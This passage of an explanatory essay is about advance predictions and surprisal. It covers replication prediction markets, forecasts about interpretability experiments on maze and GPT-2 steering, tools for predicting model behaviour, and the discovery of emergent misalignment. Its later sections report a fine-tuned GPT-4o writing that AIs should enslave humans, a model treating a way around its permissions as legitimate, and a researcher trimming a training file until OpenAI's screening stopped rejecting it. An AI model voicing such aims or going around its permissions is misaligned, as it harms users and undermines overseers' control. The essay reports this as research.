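| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 | 13 (62%) | 0.63 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| Forsell and colleagues (2019) | 24 | 11 (46%) | 0.64 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
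| All four | 103 | 50 (49%) | 0.63 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

Low prices predicted outcomes more reliably than high ones. Of the 31 findings with final prices below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the 72 with higher prices. Some of those 25 may still be true, because the first two replication projects used samples that could easily miss an effect smaller than the original study reported. The 2018 project used much larger samples, which may be one reason its results were easier to predict. The economics markets did no better than someone who predicted that every study would replicate.

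Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) overstated the evidence when it said, after the 2018 results, that Hanson's idea "has been validated". The 86% is the best figure of the four, and a plain survey matched it. The markets also tested only a small part of what Hanson proposed. He wanted scientists to earn their reputations, and some of their funding, by betting well, but nobody in these markets had more than about $100 to bet.

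### Letting prices choose the replications

Replicating every study in a market is expensive, so the organisers of a decision market use the prices to choose which studies to repeat. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried this with 41 online experiments from the journal *PNAS*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each and promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest.

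Under that rule alone, traders would ignore any study whose price seemed likely to finish in the middle, because contracts on a study that nobody repeats pay nothing. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore also repeated two of the remaining 17 studies, chosen at random. A winning contract on either of these paid 8.5 tokens instead of one. Since each of the 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, the expected payment was the same as for a study certain to be repeated.

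Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated (83%), as did four of the 12 lowest-priced (33%). The average prices of the two groups were 0.87 and 0.30, so the traders judged both quite well. Across all 26 repeated studies, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.51, while Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67. Choosing studies with extreme prices should make the correlation stronger, so 0.51 is less impressive than it looks.

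The market's success also depends on the resolution rule, because prices that predict replication under one definition may not predict it under another. Traders bet on whether the new effect would be statistically significant and in the original direction. Holzmeister and colleagues also checked whether the new effect was close enough to the old one for chance to explain the difference. By that standard, six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed, compared with three of the 12 lowest-priced. This second test is easy to pass when the original study was small and its estimate imprecise, so it partly favors weak studies.

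For organisers with other aims, Holzmeister and colleagues suggest repeating the studies with the lowest prices to correct false findings, or those priced near 0.50 to learn the most. The result of replicating a finding priced at 0.50 has an expected surprisal of 1 bit, compared with 0.56 bits for one priced at 0.87.

### Classic findings and new hypotheses

The newest replication results are less encouraging. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets from 2019 and 2020 that predicted whether well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Sixteen of the 28 replicated (57%), while prices averaged 0.70. The markets were right about 18 of the 28 outcomes (64%), two more than always predicting success would have been.

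The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 in the first round of markets and 0.56 in the second, though with so few studies the difference could easily be chance. The task may have been harder than in earlier markets, because for eight of the studies, traders had to judge whether enough of several separate results would replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis, and they ask readers to treat it with caution. They conclude that markets can complement replications but not replace them.

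Predicting the result of a new experiment is harder than predicting whether an old one will replicate. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, opened markets on 22 hypotheses about what makes groups want to innovate, before other researchers tested them in an online game. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as probable under it as under its rival. Only six met that standard, although prices averaged 0.58. Final prices were on the right side of 0.50 for 11 of the 22 hypotheses, no better than chance.

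With 22 hypotheses and 39 traders, this is weak evidence that markets fail on new research. The correlation between final price and outcome was 0.31, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.48 when Viganola and colleagues averaged the prices from the second half of the trading period, so a few late trades may have distorted the final prices. They also point to the more basic difficulty that people betting on a new experiment have no original evidence whose strength they can check, as they would with a replication.

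### Surveys and p-values as cheaper rivals

Prediction markets take more money and work than surveys and improve on them only slightly, if at all. Dreber and colleagues put about $9,200 into the accounts of their active traders, and they also had to set up the trading and keep it open for weeks.

In the pooled data, the market was right about 75 findings and the survey about 68. Gordon and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, but their test treated the two sets of forecasts as unrelated, even though the same people had made both about the same findings. The market was right about nine of the 11 findings on which the two methods disagreed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time, so the result only weakly favours the market.

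Gordon and colleagues found clearer evidence for markets when they measured the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.38 for prices and 0.42 for the survey. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggerated probabilities. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not they contained more information. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share of votes for replication as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39. In both newer studies of replications, the market beat the survey on average distance, but its lead in Brier score was small enough to be due to chance (0.19 against 0.20 for Holzmeister and colleagues, and 0.22 against 0.24 for Chandrashekar and colleagues).

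An even simpler method uses the original study's p-value instead of forecasters. A result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and a smaller p-value suggests stronger evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings replicated if the original p-value was 0.005 or less, and only 28% if it was higher. The counts consistent with these percentages are 34 of 46 and 16 of 57. Someone who predicted that only the findings in the first group would replicate would have been correct on 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market.

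This result reflects poorly on the markets, because the traders could see the original p-values and much other information. Still, the prices contain some extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups. One can also estimate Brier scores from the averages and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report. The market scores about 0.19, the survey 0.21, and a rule that assigns 74% or 28% according to p-value group 0.20. The rule has an unfair advantage, since its two percentages come from the findings it is predicting. Giving the market the same advantage, by subtracting its average overestimate of 14 percentage points from every price, improves its score to about 0.17.

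Chandrashekar et al. and Holzmeister et al. both consider the original study's p-value a practical, if somewhat less accurate, way to predict whether a finding will replicate. It is probably a sensible starting point for someone deciding which of a hundred old studies to repeat. A new experiment has no earlier p-value to use, so the choice is between a survey and a market.

### What the price records

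A market leaves a good public record of what a group expected, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. Each price is dated and can't be revised later, and anyone can use it to calculate how surprising the result was. For example, two of the 12 highest-priced studies in the decision market failed to replicate. At that group's average price, each failure had a surprisal of 2.9 bits. A psychologist who says afterwards that everyone had doubted those studies would have to explain why nobody took the chance to profit by betting against them.

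Traders had less at stake than it seems, because the organisers supplied the money and traders could lose only a possible payment, not their own savings. *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), from Simply Statistics, objects that traders contribute only opinions, because hardly any of them will have run an experiment on the question. Hanson had hoped that they would, and imagined a laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the mass of a neutrino, then makes $400,000 by betting on its secret result. But when the market's liquidity parameter, b, is 100, a trader who knows the answer for certain can make at most $69 from a contract that starts at 0.50, so the replication markets gave nobody a reason to collect new data. With such small stakes, a market can help find out what is true only by drawing on what people already know, but their opinions are enough to record how surprising a result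 is.

Those opinions come from a small group of traders. Viganola and colleagues count between 45 and 114 traders in each of the earlier markets, and not all of them traded on every study. In the first markets, a single trader who bet her whole $100 on one study could move its price from 0.50 to 0.82. The traders were also not specialists in what they were betting on. In the decision market, they rated their knowledge of the studies at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. A price of 0.80 may therefore be a poor guide to what the few people who work on a subject expected.

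Some people may also know the result before a market closes. Hanson thought this would be a minor problem because "nature has no insiders or employees", but the team running a replication can be insiders. When Dreber and colleagues' first set of markets closed, the researchers running eight of the replications already knew their results. They had promised not to share them, and the organisers barred traders from betting on their own replications. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked everyone who signed up about inside information and excluded one person, but this precaution, like the others, depends on people being honest.

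Prediction markets would be much harder to apply to quick experiments on a computer. If the researcher with the truth probe opened a market on its score, anyone with the same model could train a similar probe in an afternoon and then trade. The price would become more accurate, but it would no longer show what people expected before there was a result. Researchers have still opened markets on their own work, including some on activation additions, a way of steering language models. Another problem is that a researcher who bets on her own experiment can profit by adjusting it until it gives the result she bet on.

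Finally, somebody has to measure the outcome. Dreber and colleagues settled their contracts about five months after each set of markets closed, and paid the market price for contracts on unfinished replications. Hanson proposed a lottery to deal with the cost of judging. If a market holds too little money to pay a judge, the organisers gamble all of it. If they win, they can pay for a verdict and larger prizes, and if they lose, the contracts become worthless and no one needs a verdict. Dreber and colleagues suggest repeating a random sample of the studies, which is a similar idea that scientists are more likely to accept. Either way, traders have to give a probability for every question, while the sponsor pays to answer only some of them.

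The price does not record even the traders' own expectations. A trader who buys at 0.55 and stops at 0.60 may have reached the probability she believes, or she may have run out of money or become unwilling to risk more. The organisers of the replication markets asked each participant for a probability before trading began, and those answers show how surprised each trader should have been by the result.

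## Advance predictions in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network and how it produces behaviour. They have mostly asked readers of their blog posts how likely they thought various results were, then judged the outcomes themselves, whereas the organisers of the replication markets paid people to trade and waited for other laboratories to settle the bets.

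### What had the mouse learned?

In early 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, led a small team studying a neural network that finds cheese in mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The network received a picture of the whole maze and moved a "mouse" from the bottom-left corner, earning a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Seeking the cheese and simply heading for the top right would both have worked fairly well, so the network's success in training did not show which it had learned to do. Turner's team wanted to find out by putting the cheese elsewhere and looking inside the network.

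The team members wrote down their own predictions throughout the project. Before releasing any results, Alex Turner invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Turner favours shard theory, which holds roughly that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than one overall goal. Because he had a stake in the answer, a record of other people's predictions was better evidence that a result was surprising than his own word.

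TurnTrout also promised to publish whatever the team had found, so that readers wouldn't take the announcement as a sign that the methods had worked. He asked readers to answer from their own understanding and to mention anything they already knew. One reader said they had talked with the team and were perhaps "a bit spoiled".

Many of the questions are about mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The table shows how two readers, A and B, answered four questions. The activations mentioned in the table are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it turns its input into an output.

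| Statement | A | B | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations can at least halve how often the mouse gets the cheese, without cutting its arrivals at the corner by more than a quarter | No answer | 85% | One edit often made the mouse nearly ignore the cheese |
| The team will conclude that the network combines a policy that roughly pursues cheese with one that pursues the corner | 70% | 60% | Separate edits changed the pull of the cheese and of the corner |
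| In at least 75% of mazes, editing at most 0.01% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places | 10% | 40% | One activation was enough for nearby targets, but reliably only at the upper right |
| The network has several goals that are active in different contexts | 60% | 20% | The team concluded that it does |

The team published its main results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, less than two weeks after the questionnaire. On the last statement, the result carried 0.74 bits of surprise for A and 2.32 bits for B, who had put 70% on "something else weirder" than either one goal or several. Four readers gave the rival idea, that the network plans towards a single goal, probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%, although the reader who said 80% may have answered after the results were out. These answers differ too much for anyone to fairly say that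 the field knew all along what the team would find.

The statement about sending the mouse to other places is much harder to score. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the team could attract the mouse to a nearby target by changing a single activation. The layer they edited has 32,768 activations, so one is about 0.003% of them, well under the limit. But the method was less reliable for targets outside the upper right. *Paper*, a short post announcing further experiments, adds that the mouse becomes harder to steer the farther the target is from the path to the top-right corner. Whether the team could send the mouse to "a range of places" in 75% of mazes therefore depends on which places one counts.

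Despite the precise number in the question, the difficulty is deciding whether the edits qualify, and that choice determines which reader should be more surprised. If the edits qualify, A's surprisal is 3.32 bits and B's is 1.32. If someone rules that even editing 10% of the activations couldn't send the mouse to a proper range of places, A's surprisal is only 0.62 bits, because A had given that outcome 65%, and B's is 2.32.

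The phrase "we will conclude" is another weakness, because a reader who answers a question containing it has to predict Turner's opinion as well as the network's behaviour. One reader declined to give a probability for two such questions and wrote "conclude what you want" instead. Reader B gave the statement about combined policies a credence of 60%, or 85% if "roughly" could cover a mouse that goes for cheese only when it is close to the corner.

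A commenter on TurnTrout's questionnaire asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if a given assumption held and what it expected if the assumption failed. Without these predictions, someone whose prediction fails can blame whichever assumption she likes least. This is the reason to give each result a probability under each rival hypothesis, as the researcher with the truth probe did. The questionnaire asks for credences in shard theory's description of the network and in various experimental results, but doesn't connect the two. A reader who gave "several goals" 60% could be wrong about every edit and still not know how much to lower the 60%.

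### The team's own predictions

Turner promised that the team would later post its own answers in a retrospective, but it seems never to have appeared. None of the later forum posts that link to the questionnaire is that retrospective, and Turner has since republished the questionnaire without the promise. The private log may still have been useful to the team, but outsiders can't check how well the people who knew the network best predicted its behavior, or whether writing predictions changed anything they did.

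Turner did publish a few of his predictions, in a follow-up about the edits. To see how an edit works, suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) in the same maze without cheese. The difference, (1, 1), is the "cheese vector". If the activations are (0, 0) at some other moment, subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the network continues its computation with those values. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner computed the vector for the real network with the mouse at its starting square and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. The mouse then often behaved as though the cheese weren't there. The result would have been trivial if he had subtracted the vector only at the starting square, because that would merely have recreated the activations for a maze without cheese.

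Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, which differed in the size of the area where the cheese could appear. Turner avoided looking at the other 14 so that he could test his predictions on them. He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them. By his count it worked in all 14, though one was ambiguous and he counted another only because its mouse never went out of its way for cheese even without the vector.

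Turner decided that he had been a bit too pessimistic, but his recorded prediction can't confirm this. It came true with a surprisal of 0.32 bits, and the surprisal would have been the same if the vector had worked in exactly seven networks. If he had divided his credence among, say, zero to six, seven to eleven and twelve to fourteen successes, he could have seen how far off he was. A single threshold is quick to write, but it can't show how surprising a result on the expected side is.

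The other prediction came out of an argument within the team. Turner was optimistic that the same technique would work in language models, and a colleague objected that, if so, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He thought for five minutes and gave his first idea a 30% chance of working. He would take the difference between the network's activations on an ordinary maze and on one where the path reached farther into the top-right corner, then add that difference to the network's activations. It worked at once, drawing the mouse to the corner. Given his 30% estimate, the success had a surprisal of 1.74 bits.

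This short exchange is in some ways a better use of advance prediction than the long questionnaire. Turner had agreed beforehand what failure would mean for a belief he cared about, he had made a numerical prediction for his first attempt, and the test took less than a day. He had also failed to find a second vector in January, so failure was a real possibility.

### Markets on steering GPT-2

At the end of his post on the maze vectors, Turner asked readers to predict whether the method would also work on language models. He called the claim the algebraic value editing conjecture. If it held, one could, for example, run a model on a text that invites a nice reply and on one that doesn't, take the difference in activations, and add that "niceness vector" to the model's activations whenever it writes. Most researchers now call the general method steering.

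Three readers gave full sets of credences. The figures for "truth-telling" and "speaking French" are their credences that the team would claim to have found a vector that changed the model's writing in that way across a range of situations.

| Statement | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works for at least one vector | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| It works better in larger models | 55% | 75% | 55% |
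| If edits work well, they can be combined | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| If edits work at all, they are hard to make without substantially degrading the model's abilities | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| A vector for "truth-telling" | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| A vector for "speaking French" | 85% | 80% | 95% |

The team was to resolve each of the first four statements by "our qualitative judgment". One reader complained about this when answering the question about abilities. The reader thought the model would almost certainly become worse at predicting text, but gave only 50% because it was impossible to know how much worse the team would call "substantial". Another reader warned that the credences were predictions of how Turner would resolve the questions, not beliefs about what steering could eventually do.

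Turner's credence changed more than the readers' did. He began at 60% on a somewhat broader claim, that such edits could quickly change influences on a language model's decisions, then went down to 35% on 4 March and up to 65% on 9 March after seeing further results and related work. When he asked readers for predictions, the team had already done a preliminary investigation of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The readers didn't know the outcome, so their forecasts are still useful, but the early results could have influenced which questions the team asked.

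Martin Randall, a reader of the post, opened a group of markets on these questions on Manifold, a website where people trade with play money. Turner said he hadn't opened any himself, partly because a visible price would influence people's answers, and partly because later readers couldn't enter predictions once he had settled a market. Randall wanted to know what would surprise people as a group, and to work that out from separate comments he would have had to decide how much weight each deserved. He linked to the group of markets instead of the individual ones so that people could make up their own minds before seeing a price.

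Turner, MacDiarmid and colleagues published the results in May 2023 in *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. They experimented on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. To make its writing more loving, for instance, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by five, and added this at the sixth layer while the model continued some other text. The method required only one pair of prompts and no further training.

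David Udell, a member of the team, wrote the appendix on resolving Randall's markets, so the traders had bet on how the method's inventors would judge their own work. This hardly mattered for the main question, because the statement required only one vector that worked, and the love vector qualifies on any ordinary reading. The three readers had given the statement probabilities of 85% to 95%, so learning that it was true carried between 0.07 and 0.23 bits of surprise for them.

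The outcomes of the other questions depended more on who judged them. Turner and colleagues concluded that several of their vectors did not degrade GPT-2's abilities, which counts against the statement that such edits are hard to make safely. But they also found that multiplying a vector about weddings by 100 was too much, while a vector for anger multiplied by 2,000 still gave acceptable text. A sceptic and an enthusiast could have cited the same experiments to resolve that market in opposite ways. The question about larger models was even harder to resolve, since nearly all the work was on one model. A colleague had run some tests on a model with six billion parameters, but the team left them out.

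The judges also chose which outputs to show. Turner and colleagues disclose that they picked most of their examples as the best of three attempts, and the opening one as the best of thirty. If a vector produced a good continuation only 10% of the time, the best of thirty would include at least one good one about 96% of the time, and the best of three about 27% of the time. They also ran quantitative tests, so the evidence for steering doesn't depend on those examples. But a market on steering should have stated a success rate, because "works" can mean that a vector succeeds usually or only occasionally.

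### A dispute over sycophancy in Llama 2

People disagreed about whether a later prediction about steering had come true. The prediction was that steering would beat few-shot prompting at changing sycophancy in Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and few-shot prompting means putting a few sample questions and answers into the prompt for the model to imitate. Steering seemed to beat few-shot prompting at making the model less sycophantic, but not at making it more so. Readers could reasonably take either side because the prediction came with little explanation of what would count as one method beating the other.

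The omission affects the credence as well as the verdict. Suppose someone is 70% sure that steering is better at increasing sycophancy and 70% sure that it is better at reducing it. Her credence could be anything from 40% to 70% that it is better at both, and from 70% to 100% that it is better at one or the other. If she records only that she is "70% sure steering will win", nobody can work out how surprised she should be by a split result.

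A version like the following, with invented numbers, would have settled the matter:

> I will compare steering with few-shot prompting on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 1,000 new multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. The sycophancy score is the percentage of answers that agree with the user. Both methods will draw on the same set of example questions. For each method, I will try ten settings for reducing sycophancy and ten for increasing it on 200 separate questions. In each case I will use the most effective setting that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than two points. I will count steering as better at reducing sycophancy if its sycophancy score is at least five points lower than few-shot prompting's, and as better at increasing it if its score is at least five points higher. My credences are 0.45 that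 steering will count as better only at reducing sycophancy, 0.10 only at increasing it, 0.20 at both and 0.25 at neither.

With these credences, the split that seems to have occurred would have a surprisal of 1.15 bits, and there would be nothing to dispute. The five-point margin is larger than chance alone would usually produce, since the standard error of a difference between two such scores is at most about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. The equal number of settings also matters, because a researcher who believes in steering might otherwise tune the strength of the vector carefully and compare it with the first prompt that came to mind.

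These arguments were made when it was news that steering worked at all, and later research has made the broad question of whether it works look less useful. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of getting a model to include a chosen concept in its writing, and ordinary prompting did better than methods that intervene on activations. Reducing sycophancy is a different task, so this result doesn't settle the old dispute, but it is a reason to start with a lower credence when predicting that steering will beat prompting. Also in 2025, Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors worked on average, but that their effects varied greatly from one input to the next and went in the wrong direction on many of them. A trader who bought "yes" in 2023 was right that the effect existed, but may have expected it to be far more reliable.

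### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Turner's readers had to predict what researchers would find inside a network. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out under a fellowship programme at Anthropic, instead uses prediction to grade the tools researchers look with. Its starting point is that nobody knows the true causes of most of a language model's behaviour, so nobody can check an explanation directly. A good explanation should, however, help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were slightly different.

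In the main example, Google's model Gemma makes a mistake in some code, and the proposed explanation is that the parameter names misled it. If so, Gemma should stop making the mistake when someone renames the parameters, which is easy to test.

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE to produce thousands of such cases. It first runs a model 30 times on each prompt in a set. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, in which it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. An independent AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

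They then gave a different task to a predictor, in the main experiments Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It received the transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and had to state the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an interpretability tool up to five times. The researchers tested three tools:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once, which people or models can then label.
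- A natural-language autoencoder turns activations into a written description.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

All three tools had helped in earlier contests in which investigators examined models deliberately trained to behave oddly. Here, predictors with a tool did no better than predictors that had only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two target models, with predictors from three model families, and after various attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. They call the result surprising but give no figure for what they had expected, so readers can't judge how surprising it was.

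The tools did help in some cases. For the coding mistake, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed the predictor towards the misleading names. But other cases offset these successes, because the tool missed what mattered or misled the predictor. As an invented example, a predictor without a tool might always give 70% to the right answer, while a tool raises this to 90% half the time and lowers it to 50% the other half. The average probability would be unchanged, but the average surprisal would get slightly worse, rising from 0.51 to 0.58 bits, so the tool would be worth having only if the predictor could tell when to believe it.

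Karvonen and colleagues also looked at why the tools didn't help more. For each question, the predictor had to judge whether some feature of the prompt caused a behaviour. The tools nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could usually see these in the transcript. The tools almost never described a causal link between them, so the predictor had to infer the link from long outputs that didn't address the question.

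One limitation is measurement noise. With 30 responses, the measured frequency of a behaviour has a standard error of up to about nine percentage points, so an edit with a modest effect could easily get the wrong label. Wrong labels would make a good tool and a bad one look more alike, but they can't explain the whole result unless they are common. The trained models described below also learned to predict these outcomes much better, which would be difficult if the labels were mostly noise.

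### Does poor prediction show poor understanding?

A researcher who claims to know why a model did something should normally have a view about what it would have done under different conditions. Someone who says that the parameter names caused a coding mistake, but has no idea whether renaming them would help, hasn't understood the mistake. On this argument, the test that the three tools failed was fair. It was also easy, because most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues say that finding no benefit from the tools where causes are simple and checkable is not encouraging for cases where nobody can check.

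The argument also applies to claims that don't look like predictions. Anthropic uses tools of this kind when it prepares system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. According to one recent card, a model regarded a way around its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if it means that the model would not have gone around them if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. Nobody observed the model in that situation, and the tools have a poor record of predicting what a model would do in such cases.

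A tool that doesn't enable anyone to forecast the effect of a particular edit may still correctly identify what is going on inside a model, much as a doctor can identify an infection without knowing how the patient would have fared on a different diet. Detecting that a model is thinking about concealment, or suspects that it is being tested, is useful in itself. Karvonen and colleagues add that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer representations inside the model, and that in practice investigators concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in their test. Their comparison is also demanding, because a transcript already reveals a great deal. A tool that only confirmed the correct reading of the transcript would show no gain in this test, though an investigator might find the confirmation useful.

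Correct predictions don't guarantee understanding either. Turner correctly predicted that the cheese vector would work in most of the other maze networks, but he admitted to being confused about why any of this worked. Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, but he couldn't explain why subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. A commenter suggested that the vector changes the network's perception of the maze rather than its preferences. On this account, adding the vector makes the network detect a path to the corner that isn't there, and subtracting it does nothing when there is no path to remove. Turner and the commenter would have made the same prediction about adding the vector in a new maze despite disagreeing about what it did to the network, so they would need a test for which their accounts imply different results. Another commenter proposed editing a later layer,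 where the network might already have turned any information about paths into a preference for the corner.

Karvonen and colleagues found evidence that a model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without getting equally better at explaining it. They trained two models, one small and one large, to predict whether edits to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on a kind of case absent from their training, in which a prompt contains a hint such as a professor's opinion about the answer. When the researchers instead trained models to explain their behaviour in words, the results were weaker and mixed. A model may get better at predicting itself by learning general patterns about which edits tend to matter.

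Each answer seems right about a different kind of claim. The study is good evidence against trusting these tools, as people and agents now use them, to establish what caused a behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. The study provides much less evidence about whether the tools correctly describe what a model is representing at a given moment. A sentence such as "the model did this because it thought it was being tested" makes both kinds of claim, so an investigator needs to separate them before deciding how much a failed prediction should count.

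Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with what someone could have learned from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, hindsight bias makes it hard for an investigator who has read a tool's output to judge what it added. She could make the comparison herself by writing down her credence that an edit will change the model's behaviour, once after reading the transcript and again after consulting the tool, and then running the edit. If the tool moves her from 60% to 85% and the behaviour changes, it has reduced her surprise by half a bit. After a few dozen cases, she would know whether the tool was helping.

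## Advance predictions in studies of AI behaviour and AI's effects

Karvonen and colleagues could grade predictions of a model's behaviour because they had already decided which behaviours to ask about. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, about a behaviour that hardly anyone had thought to look for. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests.

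### How the discovery nearly didn't happen

Owain Evans leads Truthful AI, the nonprofit behind the study. He told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that no theory had led his team to the effect. The team was studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training, and wanted to know whether a model that writes insecure code can tell people that it does.

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley describes how much luck he needed. OpenAI's automatic screening rejected his training file, and he removed suspicious examples until the file passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples, so he would probably have missed it if a stricter screen had forced him to cut the file that far. He then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and its low rating of itself surprised him. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe,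 which it refused to give. Next they asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually it gave a clearly misaligned answer. The version of this question in the paper gets such an answer only about 5% of the time, so asking ten times gives about a 40% chance of seeing one.

A prediction log would have covered this result only under "something else", but it might have helped with the step before. Betley thinks one lesson is to notice when you are confused, as he was when the model rated itself so low. He noticed without a written prediction, probably because the rating was far from what he expected and he followed it up at once. If he had come back to it a month later, he might easily have decided that a model trained on bad code would describe itself as bad.

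### Surveying researchers before publication

Before releasing their paper on models trained on insecure code, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each item on a list of possible experimental results would be. The list included the real results, but the researchers didn't know which they were. This was sensible because few people would ask whether such a model praises Nazis unless they had seen one do it, so asking about that result alone could have revealed it.

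The team ran the survey after making the discovery, although some accounts say it came before the experiments. The timing doesn't make the respondents' answers less reliable, since they hadn't heard the results. However, the team knew the results when it wrote the list, and could have unintentionally made the other items sound more plausible.

Evans told AXRP that the researchers "really did not predict this kind of thing". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls the poll on how surprising the results were "a little survey" and adds that he knows of no theory that predicted the result. He doesn't say in either description how many people answered or how they rated the real results, so one can't tell whether nearly everyone found the results astonishing or most people found them somewhat odd. Ratings of surprise also can't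 be converted into surprisal, which requires a probability.

This evidence soon became useful to the team, because one referee in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* version thought the finding unsurprising. Other researchers had already identified a direction in language models' activations that controls whether they refuse requests, so the referee did not find it strange that a narrow dataset could weaken refusal generally. The team answered that refusing harmful requests differs from giving malicious answers to harmless ones. This seems right, since the fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests. The referee had also already read the result, so even a small survey of people who hadn't is better evidence of what researchers expected.

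Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment can be predicted. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its activations on each of 822 prompts were from its average activations on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to prompts whose activations had been closer to that average. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the correlation for the layer where it was strongest, after averaging scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, so forecasts for single prompts from a layer chosen beforehand would probably be less accurate.

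Anyone using this method must already know to look for malicious answers. Li and colleagues have good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, which makes it seem less like a fluke, but much less evidence that anyone could have foreseen it in January 2025. In Roese and Vohs's terms, their evidence bears on inevitability more than on foreseeability. In his April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans left open whether researchers can predict such behaviours without first finding them by accident.

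### Eight chosen questions and 48 preregistered ones

The study's best-known figure is that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. That figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, apparently because the model often answered them badly. They had also preregistered 48 other questions before seeing the model's answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the rate on a larger group of questions was 5.9%. Evans agreed with AXRP's interviewer that the rate was about 6% for the preregistered questions.

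Critics objected that the headline figure depended on hand-picked questions. The model did give misaligned answers to those eight questions 20% of the time, but the 5.9% rate on the preregistered questions is a better estimate of how it would answer questions that nobody had picked. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts. Evans told AXRP that a model fine-tuned on secure code might give 1 or 2%, perhaps because training on a narrow task makes answers to other questions more random. The rate on the preregistered questions is several times higher than that, though much lower than the headline figure.

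The referee who found the result unsurprising also wanted more questions, because the rate of misaligned answers fell so far on the preregistered ones. The referee noted that this rate was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied with results for the newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers much more often, and pointed to two larger benchmarks on which the fine-tuned model did worse. They said they had preregistered the 48 questions only to show that the effect was not limited to the original eight. They thought its exact size mattered little, because it varies with the model and the questions.

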